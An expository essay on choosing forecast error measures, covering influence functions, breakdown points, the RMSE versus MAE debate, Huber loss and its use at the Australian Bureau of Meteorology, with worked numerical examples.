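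Statisticians describe this sensitivity with the influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced. It measures the effect of a very small contamination at one point. Let T(F) be the best forecast for a distribution F. Take a small share ε of the probability away from F in equal proportion everywhere and put it on a single outcome z. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) gives the definition as

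influence of z = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [T(contaminated F) − T(F)] / ε

The contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εz, which differs from the original mean μ by ε(z − μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence of z, which is z − μ. An outcome twice as far from μ therefore has twice the effect, and the effect has no upper limit.

An outcome, however extreme, has limited influence if the slope of the penalty is bounded. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) gives this condition for a wider class of models. The slope is never steeper than 1 for absolute error or δ for Huber loss, but for squared error it keeps getting steeper as the error grows, so an outlier's influence has no limit.

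The breakdown point measures resistance to many bad values instead of a tiny contamination. It is the smallest share of the observations that somebody would have to replace with arbitrary values to push the estimate to infinity. With n observations, the best forecasts compare as follows:

| Best forecast | Influence of an outcome z | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | z − μ | 1/n |
| Median m | +1/(2f) if z is above m, −1/(2f) if below | about ½ |
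| Huber forecast h | z − h, clipped to ±δ, divided by p | about ½ |
| MSLE forecast g | (1 + g) × ln[(1 + z)/(1 + g)] | 1/n |

Here f is the probability density at the median, and p is the probability of an outcome within δ of h. The influence of z on the MSLE forecast has no upper limit, but it has a lower limit for quantities that can't be negative, because z can't fall below 0.

Clipping determines the breakdown point of Huber loss by limiting each value's pull on the forecast to δ. If m of the n values are bad, their total upward pull is at most mδ, and the remaining values can pull back with up to (n − m)δ. The bad values can therefore move the forecast arbitrarily far only if m is at least half of n. In the example, replacing both the 101 and the 102 with 1,000 raises the Huber forecast to only 101 and leaves the median at 100. Replacing the 100 as well raises the Huber forecast to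 998 and the median to 1,000.

A high breakdown point doesn't by itself make an estimator good. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that a constant estimator has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible. A forecaster who predicts 100 every day, whatever the data, is perfectly robust in this sense. Among estimators that increase by a constant when that constant is added to every value, the highest possible breakdown point is one half, which the median reaches.

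The breakdown point is also of little use for judging ordinary damage. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call it "very pessimistic" because it covers only the worst case. They instead ask how many observations would have to be changed to move an estimate by a chosen amount. In the five-value example, changing one value can move the median by at most 1 and the Huber forecast by at most 1.25, so moving either by 2 takes two bad values. This approach also distinguishes the mean from the MSLE forecast, which have the same breakdown point. One bad value of 4,602 raises the mean to 1,000, while raising the MSLE forecast to 1,000 takes a value of about 9.9 million.

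A single value has a limited influence on the median and the Huber forecast, but that influence can still be large. Suppose the values are 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, which might be sales of a product that customers buy in bulk or not at all. If one of the 100s becomes a 0, the median drops from 100 to 0 and the Huber forecast with δ = 3 drops from 98 to 2, while the mean only falls from 60 to 40. This corresponds to a small f or a small p in the table, where there is little probability near the middle to hold the forecast in place. When data fall into two separate groups of similar size, the mean can be the more stable forecast.

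The influence function also applies to a predictive distribution, where z is an unlikely outcome rather than a past record. Taggart proves that the Huber forecast depends only on the distribution within δ of the forecast. Any outcome more than δ above the forecast could become ten times larger without changing the forecast. Taggart notes that this helps when the tail is hard to model and the user wants a number that describes the distribution's broad center. It is a drawback when the user cares about the tail.

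*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 economic indicators, using models refitted every month. After the Covid-19 outbreak, forecasts from models fitted with an absolute-type loss remained stable and plausible, while forecasts from a model fitted with squared error became erratic. This fits the theory, but the squared-error forecasts came from ordinary least squares, which normally has no penalty on large coefficients. The other models had one, and that difference may explain some of the instability. The jump in unemployment was also real. Resisting it made sense for forecasting the calmer months that followed, but was no use to anyone who needed a warning of the jump.

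### When a robust measure helps

The case for a robust measure is strongest when the outliers are recording faults. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Huber (1992, reprinted from 1964) developed the theory for data that mostly follow a normal distribution but contain some contamination from another source. In that setting the outliers carry no information about the quantity of interest, so an estimate that limits their influence loses little. The same reasoning supports using MAE or Huber loss to rank forecasters on records that nobody has time to check. Correcting the faults is better still, because bad records inflate the scores even when they don't change the ranking.

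If the outlier is a failed forecast, the right measure depends on how much harm the failure does, as in the original comparison of A and B. The data are sound in this case, so a measure's resistance to bad data is no reason to use it.

Robust measures can mislead when the extremes are real. Suppose a river stands at 100 cm on 99 days and reaches 200 cm on one. One forecaster predicts 100 cm every day. A second is wrong by 1 cm on each ordinary day but predicts 180 cm on the day of the flood. The first has the better MAE (1.00 against 1.19), although the second has a much better MSE (4.99 against 100). The second also has the better mean Huber loss with δ = 3 (1.05 against 2.96), because the loss for a 1 cm error is only 0.5. If those errors were 3 cm instead, the first forecaster would have the better Huber loss (2.96 against 5.01), but the second would still have the better MSE.

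Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors, averaged with an ordinary mean, when it is important to capture the outliers. But for series with outliers, the flow chart in their guide suggests measures on the assumption that the user wants to resist them. A reader who follows the chart to choose a measure for flood levels, or for sudden changes in wind power, could end up with one that resists the outliers they need to capture.

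Scoring forecasters only on the extreme days rewards them for always predicting an extreme. If only the flood counts, a forecaster who predicts 200 cm every day gets a perfect score despite 99 false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that when forecasts are evaluated only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", and even the most skillful forecaster can look bad. Under squared error, the best forecast is then the average outcome given that an extreme happens, however unlikely the extreme is.

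The problem has affected comparisons of weather models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora) with the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land. The forecasts started at 708 different times in 2022 and ran up to ten days ahead. A record was a value more extreme than any in the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017.

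When the researchers averaged squared errors only over the cases where a record was broken, the physics-based model tended to do best. They then used a version of squared error that concentrates on values beyond the old record and counts both misses and false alarms. On that measure, the AI models generally did better. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so most of their penalty came from misses. The physics-based model predicted records more often, and most of its penalty came from false alarms, which the first average leaves out.

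That result doesn't show that the AI models are better at forecasting extremes. The version of squared error that includes false alarms is also lopsided, because it penalizes a false alarm more than an equally large miss. If the old record is 40°C, a forecast of 41°C when the actual value is 39°C has a penalty of 3, while a forecast of 39°C when the actual value is 41°C has a penalty of 1. The measure is also consistent for the mean, which suits models trained on squared error. Biegert and colleagues found that the differences in score came mainly from how high or low the forecasts were, and much less from how well they distinguished record-breaking days from others. A heatwave service for which a miss does far more harm than a false alarm could reasonably prefer the physics-based model.

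Deleting the flood day from the evaluation would cause the reverse problem, because the forecaster who missed the flood would then have a perfect record. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* shows that merely sorting forecasts by their outcomes biases an evaluation. To look at some days separately without this bias, an evaluator can choose them using information from before the outcome, such as heavy rain upstream the day before. The score then includes both the floods that followed and the false alarms.

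## The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Since 2005, environmental scientists have argued over whether to report RMSE or MAE as a model's average error. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure and wanted all comparisons of average model error to use MAE. Many researchers followed their advice, which prompted Chai and Draxler (2014) to defend RMSE in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traced the question back to 1757 and replied to both sides that the comparison can be a "false dichotomy", because each measure is best for a different distribution of errors.

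### What RMSE adds to MAE

The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. For the absolute errors, the mean of the squares is the MSE and the mean is the MAE. Rearranging gives

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of |e|

where the variance divides by n. RMSE therefore combines the average size of the errors with how unequal their sizes are. Forecaster A, who was 2 too high every day, has no variance in the absolute errors, so both measures are 2. Forecaster B, who was 8 too high on one day in five, has an MAE of 1.6 and absolute errors with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the RMSE is √(1.6² + 3.2²), or 3.58. A conference abstract, *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), suggests plotting the MAE on one axis and this standard deviation on the other. RMSE is then the distance from the origin.

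A variance can't be negative, so RMSE is never below MAE. The upper limit comes from squaring the sum of the absolute errors. The result contains every e² plus the products of different absolute errors, none of which is negative, so Σe² ≤ (Σ|e|)². In terms of the two measures, n × RMSE² ≤ n² × MAE², and therefore

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

RMSE reaches the upper limit when one forecast carries all the error, as B's fifth day does (1.6 × √5 = 3.58).

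The ratio of RMSE to MAE shows how unevenly the error is spread. Its values for some standard cases are below, and those for the three distributions assume a large sample. The Laplace distribution is symmetric, with a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal.

| Errors | RMSE ÷ MAE |
|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 |
| Uniform, centered on zero | 1.15 |
| Normal, centered on zero | 1.25 |
| Laplace, centered on zero | 1.41 |
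| All the error in one of n forecasts | √n |

The ratio of RMSE to MAE can't identify the error distribution by itself. Bias lowers the ratio. If a forecast is 2 too high on average and its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 1.11. Mixing easy and hard forecasts raises it. If half the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half are normal with a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 1.40, almost the same as the 1.41 of a Laplace distribution.

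### The case against RMSE

Willmott and Matsuura object that RMSE depends on the average size of the errors, the variability of their sizes, and the square root of the number of errors. MAE depends only on the average size, so they call it unambiguous. In their example, as Chai and Draxler recount it, several sets of four errors all have an MAE of 2, while the RMSE varies from 2 to 4. These are the lowest and highest values possible for four errors with that MAE, so the set with an RMSE of 2 must have four errors of size 2, and the set with an RMSE of 4 must have one error of size 8 and three perfect forecasts.

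The identity shows that RMSE depends on variability, but n doesn't appear in it. Copying a set of 100 errors ten times over multiplies n by ten and leaves RMSE unchanged. The √n appears in the upper limit on RMSE, which real errors seldom approach. RMSE keeps growing as more errors are drawn from the same distribution only if the tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite.

The charge that RMSE is ambiguous depends on defining "average error" as the mean of the absolute errors, which makes MAE the correct measure by definition. Chai and Draxler reply that MAE is ambiguous in the same way, since sets of errors with the same RMSE can have different MAEs. With four errors and an RMSE of 2, for example, the MAE can be anything from 1 to 2.

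Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura restated the case in 2017 in the Earth-science magazine Eos. They say that RMSE "erratically" overestimates the average error, and that readers of the RMSEs published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change probably think climate models are less accurate than they are. This is a fair warning about communication, though the choice of measure doesn't change a model's errors. For unbiased normal errors, an RMSE of 2°C corresponds to an average miss of about 1.6°C, so a reader who takes the RMSE as the average miss will overestimate it.

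The Eos article also points out that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, as happens when A's forecasts are replaced with B's. It concludes that comparing competing models by their RMSEs "lacks merit". That doesn't follow, because although RMSE is a poor guide to MAE, someone who needs the mean has no reason to want a guide to MAE. In Gneiting's simulation, a pessimist who forecast the same number every day had a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than a statistician who forecast the true mean.

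### The case for RMSE

Chai and Draxler explicitly assume that the errors are unbiased and normally distributed. Under that assumption, the standard deviation describes the whole distribution, and RMSE estimates the standard deviation. They drew five random samples of errors at each sample size from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 for samples of four errors and from 1.00 to 1.05 for samples of 100, and it was 1.00 for every sample of 100,000. For samples of 4 or 10, they advise listing the errors themselves.

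Chai and Draxler (2014) say that 100 errors are enough to recover the standard deviation to within 5%, but they were a little lucky with the five samples they drew. For normal errors, the standard error of RMSE is about σ/√(2n), or 7% of σ when n is 100, so nearly half of all such samples would miss by more than 5%.

MAE also gives the standard deviation under the same assumption. As the number of forecasts grows, MAE approaches √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation, so multiplying it by 1.25 gives the same information about the distribution as RMSE. RMSE's remaining advantage is that its estimate is modestly more precise.

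The assumption that errors are normally distributed often fails. Chai and Draxler cite earlier work by Chai and colleagues, who compared modeled nitrogen dioxide with satellite data and got RMSEs between 1.63 and 2.29 times the MAEs. A large sample from a single normal distribution can't produce ratios that high, because its ratio is about 1.25 without bias and lower with it. Either the errors had long tails or they were much larger in some places than in others, and in both cases the RMSE alone didn't describe them fully.

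Some of their other arguments are weaker:

- They say that MAE suits uniformly distributed errors. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, compare the absolute and root-mean-square deviations as estimates of spread, and the absolute deviation does worse for uniform data (60% efficiency) than for normal data (88%). Hodson rejects the claim too.
- They prefer RMSE because it usually varies more from model to model, and so discriminates better. But MSE varies more still and ranks the models exactly as RMSE does. Some of the extra variation may also be noise from a few large errors.
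- They allow that it might be justifiable to throw out outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors. This sits badly with their claim that the normal distribution already accounts for outliers, since it makes such errors practically impossible.

Chai and Draxler are right that RMSE obeys the triangle inequality. Any measure of distance must obey this rule, which says that going directly from a to c is never longer than going through b. Willmott and colleagues had argued that measures based on squares break the rule, using distances of 2, 3 and 4. The 4 is less than 2 + 3, but its square, 16, is more than 4 + 9. Chai and Draxler reply that this example breaks the rule for MSE but not for RMSE, which is ordinary straight-line distance divided by √n. Their point does little to settle the dispute, because a measure doesn't have to be a distance to rank forecasters, and MSE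 gives the same ranking as RMSE even though it breaks the rule.

Chai and Draxler recommend using several measures together, usually including both RMSE and MAE, and don't call RMSE superior. Hodson objects that publishing both without saying how to weigh them leaves readers to decide which matters.

### The likelihood argument

Hodson derives the choice between RMSE and MAE from probability. The likelihood of a model is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data under that model. Among models that were equally plausible beforehand, the one with the highest likelihood is the best supported.

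Assume that the errors are independent of each other and all come from one normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The density of an error e is then

[1/(σ√(2π))] × exp(−e²/(2σ²))

The likelihood of n errors is the product of n such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log-likelihood = −n ln σ − (n/2) ln(2π) − Σe²/(2σ²)

For any σ, only the last term depends on the forecasts, and it is largest when Σe² is smallest. Minimizing MSE (or RMSE) therefore maximizes the likelihood.

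If the errors instead come from a Laplace distribution with scale b, the density is [1/(2b)] × exp(−|e|/b), and the same steps give

log-likelihood = −n ln(2b) − Σ|e|/b

This is largest when Σ|e| is smallest, so minimizing MAE gives the maximum likelihood.

Hodson proposes weighting the two measures by their likelihoods. The best-fitting σ is the RMSE and the best-fitting b is the MAE, so the log-likelihoods are −n(ln RMSE + 1.419) for the normal and −n(ln MAE + 1.693) for the Laplace. The normal fits better when RMSE ÷ MAE is below e^0.274, or about 1.32, and the Laplace fits better above that. By this test, MAE suits the nitrogen dioxide errors better.

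If the errors are symmetric and the aim is to estimate a central value, minimizing RMSE and minimizing MAE both estimate the same value. Using the measure that doesn't match the distribution of the errors only means that more data is needed to estimate it as accurately. Hodson's claim that such a mismatch makes any inference "biased" is therefore too strong in this case.

### How much precision is at stake

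Suppose a forecaster estimates the center μ of a symmetric distribution with variance σ² from n past values, using either their mean or their median. In a large sample, the variance of either estimate is the average squared influence of one observation, divided by n. An observation z has influence z − μ on the mean, so the mean's variance is σ²/n. Its influence on the median always has size 1/(2f), where f is the density at the median, so the median's variance is 1/(4f²n).

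For normal data f is 1/(σ√(2π)), which makes the median's variance πσ²/(2n). The median's efficiency relative to the mean is the mean's variance divided by the median's, which is 2/π here, or about 64%. The median therefore needs 157 observations to be as precise as the mean of 100. For Laplace data σ² is 2b² and f is 1/(2b), so the variances are 2b²/n for the mean and b²/n for the median. The efficiency is 200%, and the median needs 50 observations to be as precise as the mean of 100.

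The scores themselves are also estimates, and for normal errors the gap in efficiency is smaller here. RMSE and MAE converge to different values, so their standard errors should be compared as percentages of the scores. With 100 normal errors, these are 7.1% for RMSE and 7.6% for MAE. Squaring the ratio gives MAE an efficiency of 88% relative to RMSE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* calls MAE the more robust choice partly because it has the lower sampling variance. For normal errors, that variance is lower only because MAE is itself smaller than RMSE.

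If two forecasters' error distributions have the same shape and differ only in scale, both measures rank the same forecaster first in the long run, and the more efficient measure will usually do so with less data. If the shapes differ, as A's and B's do, the two measures can rank the forecasters differently however much data there is, so efficiency can't settle the disagreement.

### Tukey's contaminated data

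The figure of 88% comes from an argument between the statistician Ronald Fisher and the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Eddington had recommended the mean absolute deviation as a measure of spread in 1914. Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, compared it with the root-mean-square deviation, which is better for strictly normal data. But Hodson reports that Fisher let Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often did better in practice because observations usually include some outliers.

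In 1960 the statistician John Tukey asked how many outliers it takes for the mean absolute deviation to be as efficient a measure of spread as the standard deviation. He took a normal population and added small amounts of another with the same mean and three times the standard deviation (quoted in *John Tukey and Robustness*, Kafadar, 2003). According to Gerstenberger and Vogel, Tukey found that the two measures are equally efficient when 0.8% of the observations come from the wider population.

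The true figure is much lower. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives 0.18% and credits the correction to Peter Huber. Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate 0.175%, or about one observation in 570. Their formulas also give the efficiency at other levels of contamination. The last column below comes from applying the variance formulas for the mean and median to the same mixtures.

| Share from the wider population | Absolute deviation relative to root-mean-square, for spread | Median relative to mean, for the center |
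|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 64% |
| 0.175% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.8% | 135% | 67% |
| 5% | 203% | 83% |
| 10% | 190% | 100% |

At Tukey's 0.8% contamination, the absolute deviation is already much more precise. Even a little contamination matters because the precision of a root-mean-square deviation depends on the average fourth power of the deviations. For observations from the wider population, that average is 81 times as large as for ordinary ones. If 0.175% of observations come from the wider population, the overall average fourth power rises by 14%, while the variance rises by only 1.4%.

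Nobody would notice such contamination by looking at the data. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two observations from the wider population, and each would have only a one in three chance of lying more than three ordinary standard deviations from the center. Clean normal data produce two or three such values per 1,000 anyway. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, considers the decisive insight to be that standard methods can be extremely sensitive to barely detectable departures from normality.

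These figures are for large samples. Gerstenberger and Vogel also simulated 100,000 samples at each of several sizes. With 0.8% contamination, the absolute deviation's efficiency was 133% for samples of 500, 120% for samples of 50 and 100% for samples of 5.

Tukey's result is a good reason to distrust RMSE as a precise summary of a model's errors, but a much weaker reason to forecast the median, because the last column changes slowly. The median is less efficient than the mean until about 10% of the data are contaminated. (Hampel says the median is more efficient at 10%, but the formula gives equal efficiencies.) The pattern is similar for t-distributions, which look like the normal but have longer tails. Hampel cites an analysis of nine long series of careful observations, whose errors resembled t-distributions with 5 to 9 degrees of freedom. For the longest-tailed of these, with 5 degrees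 of freedom, the absolute deviation is 235% as efficient as the root-mean-square deviation, but the median is only 96% as efficient as the mean.

### Efficient estimation and the user's purpose

Likelihood helps a forecaster get the most from noisy data, but it doesn't determine which number a user needs. With symmetric errors this hardly matters, because the mean and median coincide. The most efficient forecasting method can even be one that minimizes a different measure from the one used to judge the forecast. Suppose a user loses a fixed sum per unit of error, so MAE is the right score, and a forecaster has 25 past values from a normal distribution. Forecasting their mean gives an expected MAE about 1% lower than forecasting their median, because the mean estimates the distribution's center more precisely.

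The choice matters when errors are skewed. Suppose rainfall on wet days follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 mm, and a reservoir manager needs the total for 100 wet days. Forecasting the mean gives 1,000 mm, which is right on average. Forecasting the median, 6.93 mm a day, gives 693 mm.

Hodson suggests MAE as a reasonable first choice for daily rainfall, because exponential variables tend to produce Laplace-like errors. RMSE ÷ MAE is 1.36 for a forecast of 10 mm and 1.51 for a forecast of 6.93 mm, so by likelihood the Laplace fits the errors better than the normal in both cases. But choosing the forecast by MAE makes the manager's total 31% too low.

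But the Laplace distribution is symmetric and these errors aren't. Over the 100 days, the expected log-likelihood is −372 for the best normal distribution, −363 for the best Laplace and −330 for the exponential itself. An exponential distribution with mean m has a log-likelihood of −n ln m − Σy/m, which is largest when m is the average of the observations, so maximizing the right likelihood gives the mean. Hodson allows for this by limiting MAE to symmetric errors and recommending building a better likelihood when neither standard one fits.

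Even with the right likelihood, a forecaster must choose which feature of the fitted distribution to report, depending on what the user needs. The fitted exponential distribution has a mean of 10 mm, a median of 6.93 mm and a 95% quantile of 30 mm. The reservoir manager needs the mean, while an engineer sizing a drain may need the 95% quantile.

Hampel, an advocate of robust methods, accepts that they don't apply when the goal is to estimate the expected value of a highly variable quantity, such as income. He also warns against the opposite mistake of always estimating the expected value of the observations, "however wrong they be". The manager wants the mean of the rain that fell, but a faulty gauge can distort the recorded mean. If the gauge records 1% of days at ten times their true value, the mean rises to 10.9 mm and the total to 1,090 mm, which is 9% too high. The median barely moves,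 but the total estimated from it, about 702 mm, is still 30% too low.

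## Huber loss: quadratic for small errors, linear for large ones

For the contaminated data Tukey studied, neither the mean nor the median was a satisfactory estimate of a distribution's center. A few extreme values can pull the mean far from the center, and the median wastes about a third of the information in clean normal data. In 1964, Huber looked for the best estimate when a small share of the data is bad and the distribution of the bad values is unknown, and this work produced Huber loss. Using the loss to score forecasts, rather than to estimate a center, needs a separate justification.

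### The problem Huber solved

Suppose each observation comes from a normal distribution with center μ and standard deviation σ, except for a small share ε that comes from some other distribution. The statistician knows ε, but all they know about the other distribution is that it is symmetric around μ. *The main contributions of robust statistics to statistical science* (Ronchetti, 2020) describes Huber's approach as a game between Nature and the statistician. The statistician picks a penalty and estimates μ by the number with the lowest total penalty over the data, aiming for an estimate with low variance in large samples. Nature picks the other distribution to make that variance high.

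The statistician's best choice is Huber loss. The most damaging contamination then lies entirely more than δ from the center, but moving it further out does no extra harm, because every value beyond δ has the same pull on the estimate. The best δ depends on ε. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, gives the equation

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where k is δ/σ, φ(k) is the standard normal density at k, and Φ(−k) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below −k. If 5% of the data are bad, k is 1.40. The table compares the large-sample variance of three estimates, in multiples of σ²/n.

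| Estimate | Clean normal data | 5% contamination, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | no limit |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| Huber (δ = 1.4σ) | 1.05 | 1.26 |

The Huber estimate has about 5% more variance than the squared-error estimate when the data are clean, but it limits how much outliers can distort the result.

This result assumes symmetric contamination. A faulty gauge that always reads too high biases all three estimates, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Loh shows that the median has the smallest worst-case bias. With 5% of the data far off on one side, the median shifts by 0.066σ and the Huber estimate by 0.088σ.

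Huber's theorem is about estimating a center from noisy data. The right penalty for a forecaster's errors depends on the consequences of those errors, so the theorem doesn't imply that Huber loss is the right choice.

### Between squared and absolute error

The quadratic and linear pieces of Huber loss meet at the threshold δ with the same slope. The quadratic piece, ½e², has slope e, which equals δ when the error reaches the threshold, and the linear piece has slope δ beyond it. The curve therefore has no corner, unlike absolute error, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The slope of Huber loss is the error clipped to the range from −δ to δ.

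If δ is large enough that no absolute error exceeds it, mean Huber loss is half the MSE. As δ shrinks towards zero, every penalty does too, but the penalty divided by δ approaches |e|, since beyond the threshold it equals |e| − ½δ. Dividing every penalty by the same δ doesn't change how forecasters rank, so Huber loss with a tiny δ ranks them the same way as MAE, apart from near-ties.

Forecaster A is 2 too high every day, while forecaster B is 8 too high on one day in five and exact on the others. For any δ up to 2, A's mean Huber loss is 2δ − ½δ² and B's is 1.6δ − 0.1δ², so A's loss minus B's is 0.4δ(1 − δ). B has the lower loss when δ is below 1, as it does under MAE. They tie on 1.5 at δ = 1, and A has the lower loss at every larger δ, as it does under MSE.

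### The Huber mean

Taggart calls the best forecast under Huber loss the Huber mean. It is the number x at which the clipped errors average zero over the predictive distribution. He also gives a geometric version. Let F(t) be the probability that the outcome is t or less, and plot it against t. The Huber mean is the x for which

area under F from x − δ to x = area above F (and below 1) from x to x + δ

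For the exponential distribution with mean 1, F(t) is 1 − e^(−t). The area on the left is δ − e^(−x)(e^δ − 1), and the area on the right is e^(−x)(1 − e^(−δ)). Setting them equal and collecting terms gives

δ = e^(−x)(e^δ − e^(−δ)) = 2e^(−x) sinh δ

x = ln(2 sinh δ / δ)

With δ = 0.6, the Huber mean is ln 2.122, or about 0.752. The formula holds for δ up to about 0.80. For larger δ, the left-hand area is cut off at zero, the lowest possible outcome, and x solves x = 1 − e^(−(x + δ)) instead.

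| δ | Huber mean |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 (the median) | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0.981 |
| no limit (the mean) | 1 |

The areas stop at x − δ and x + δ, so the Huber mean doesn't depend on how far beyond those limits an outcome lies. With δ = 0.6, the upper limit is 1.352, and about 26% of the probability lies above it. If all of those outcomes were ten times larger, the mean would rise from 1 to about 6.5, but the Huber mean would stay at 0.752.

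*Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023) notes that Huber loss is strictly consistent for the Huber mean, which makes the Huber mean elicitable. Huber loss isn't consistent for the mean or the median.

The Huber mean lies between the median and the mean here, but Taggart warns against assuming this of Huber loss in general. His example is a lopsided version of the loss that gives a weight of 0.7 to forecasts that are too low and 0.3 to forecasts that are too high. Under the same exponential distribution with δ = 0.6, the best forecast is 1.139, which is below the best forecasts under the matching lopsided versions of absolute error (1.204) and squared error (1.347).

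The ordinary, symmetric Huber mean can also fall outside the range between the median and the mean. For five equally likely outcomes of 90, 100, 100, 105 and 105, the median and the mean are both 100, but the Huber mean with δ = 3 is 101.5. The 90 pulls the mean down to 100, and clipping removes most of that pull.

The Huber mean shares some of the median's drawbacks. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 30 units otherwise, the Huber mean with δ = 3 is 2, much closer to the median of 0 than to the mean of 12. Like medians, the Huber means of separate quantities don't generally sum to the Huber mean of their total. For two independent quantities that each follow the exponential distribution above, the Huber means with δ = 0.6 sum to 1.505, while the Huber mean of the total is 1.702.

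One advantage of Huber loss over MAE is that it narrows the range of best forecasts when the median isn't unique. If an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, every number from 0 to 10 is a median. With δ = 3, the best Huber forecasts run only from 3 to 7, and with δ of 5 or more, the only one is 5.

### Two preferences at the Bureau of Meteorology

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology wanted to know whether automated forecasts could replace the ones its meteorologists adjusted by hand. The comparison was straightforward for the probability of rain, because the bureau had defined what that forecast meant. Forecasters had no stated target for daily maximum temperature, and the problem extended beyond temperature. *Using Evidence to Streamline Forecast Production* (Foley, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) describes "service tensions" at the bureau, in which one number in the forecast database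 had to serve several products with competing requirements, and forecasters balanced those requirements by hand.

A team at the bureau therefore started from the errors and looked for a measure to fit. Taggart reports that it left out measures that treat forecasts that are too high and too low differently. It then settled on two preferences:

1. Five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C.
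2. An error of 9°C and a perfect forecast are better than an error of 8°C and an error of 4°C.

The first rests on the anecdotal evidence about the public's reactions. The second reflects the bureau's reputation. Once a forecast is 8°C out, the embarrassment is nearly complete, and a ninth degree adds little. Taggart calculated how each measure scores the four sets of errors:

| Measure | Five errors of 1°C | One error of 4°C in five forecasts | Errors of 9°C and 0°C | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
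|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MSE | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Mean Huber loss (δ = 3) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

MAE violates the first preference, and MSE narrowly violates the second, because 40 is lower than 40.5. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C satisfies both, so the team chose it.

The two preferences support the shape of Huber loss but give little reason to choose a threshold of 3°C, because every threshold above 0.5°C and below 8°C satisfies both. The team could have narrowed the range by asking how many errors of 1°C do as much harm as one error of 4°C. Under Huber loss, the answer is 7 if δ = 1 and 15 if δ = 3. People may struggle to give an exact figure, but most could say whether 7 or 15 is closer.

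The bureau later used Huber loss for minimum temperature and for hourly temperature, dew point and wind speed, changing the threshold when necessary.

### Official and automated forecasts for Sydney

Taggart then compared automated and official forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature at Sydney's Observatory Hill, from July 2018 to June 2020. The automated system blends several weather models after correcting their biases. The meteorologists who issue the official forecast can see the automated one and change it.

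The slides *Huber loss as a scoring function* (Taggart, Jack and colleagues, 2020) report a Huber loss, with δ = 3, of 1.001 for the official forecasts and 1.182 for the automated ones, which makes the official forecasts about 15% better. The p-value was 0.00065, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. But Taggart also tried another measure that is consistent for the same Huber mean, and the automated forecasts scored slightly better on it, with a p-value of 0.33.

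Much of the disagreement comes from one hot day, 19 December 2019, when the official forecast was 40.4°C, the automated forecast was 35.4°C, and the temperature reached 39.3°C. The official forecast missed by 1.1°C, for a Huber loss of 0.6, and the automated one missed by 3.9°C, for a Huber loss of 7.2. Under the other measure, the official forecast's penalty is about 12 times the automated one's.

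The second measure can do this because it gives some temperatures far more weight than others. Taggart extends the result of Ehm and colleagues to the Huber mean: every measure consistent for it is a mixture of simple penalties, one for each level at which a user might decide to act. Unlike in the earlier result, each penalty stops growing at δ. Huber loss weights all decision levels equally, but the second measure multiplies the weight by about 7.4 for each extra degree, so 40°C counts roughly 485 million times as much as 30°C. On 19 December the official forecast was too high, which put its error at the most heavily weighted levels.

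So even after agreeing on a target, someone has to decide which temperatures matter most before we can say which forecaster is better. But nobody would choose that second measure to run a weather service, and its p-value of 0.33 is no evidence that the automated forecasts were better. Taggart's more sensible alternative gives extra weight only to decision levels below 5°C and above 35°C, and the weight rises gradually with distance from those thresholds. The official forecasts scored better again on that measure, with a p-value of 0.0015.

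The bureau can learn more by looking at each decision level separately than from any of these totals. Replacing the official forecasts with automated ones would have made almost no difference to users who act at levels below about 28°C, but the official forecasts were better for levels from the high 20s to the mid-30s. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, found a similar pattern across Australia in the summer of 2019–20. The two systems had similar ordinary MSE, but the official forecasts did better one to three days ahead on a version of MSE restricted to levels in the top 3% of each station's climate.

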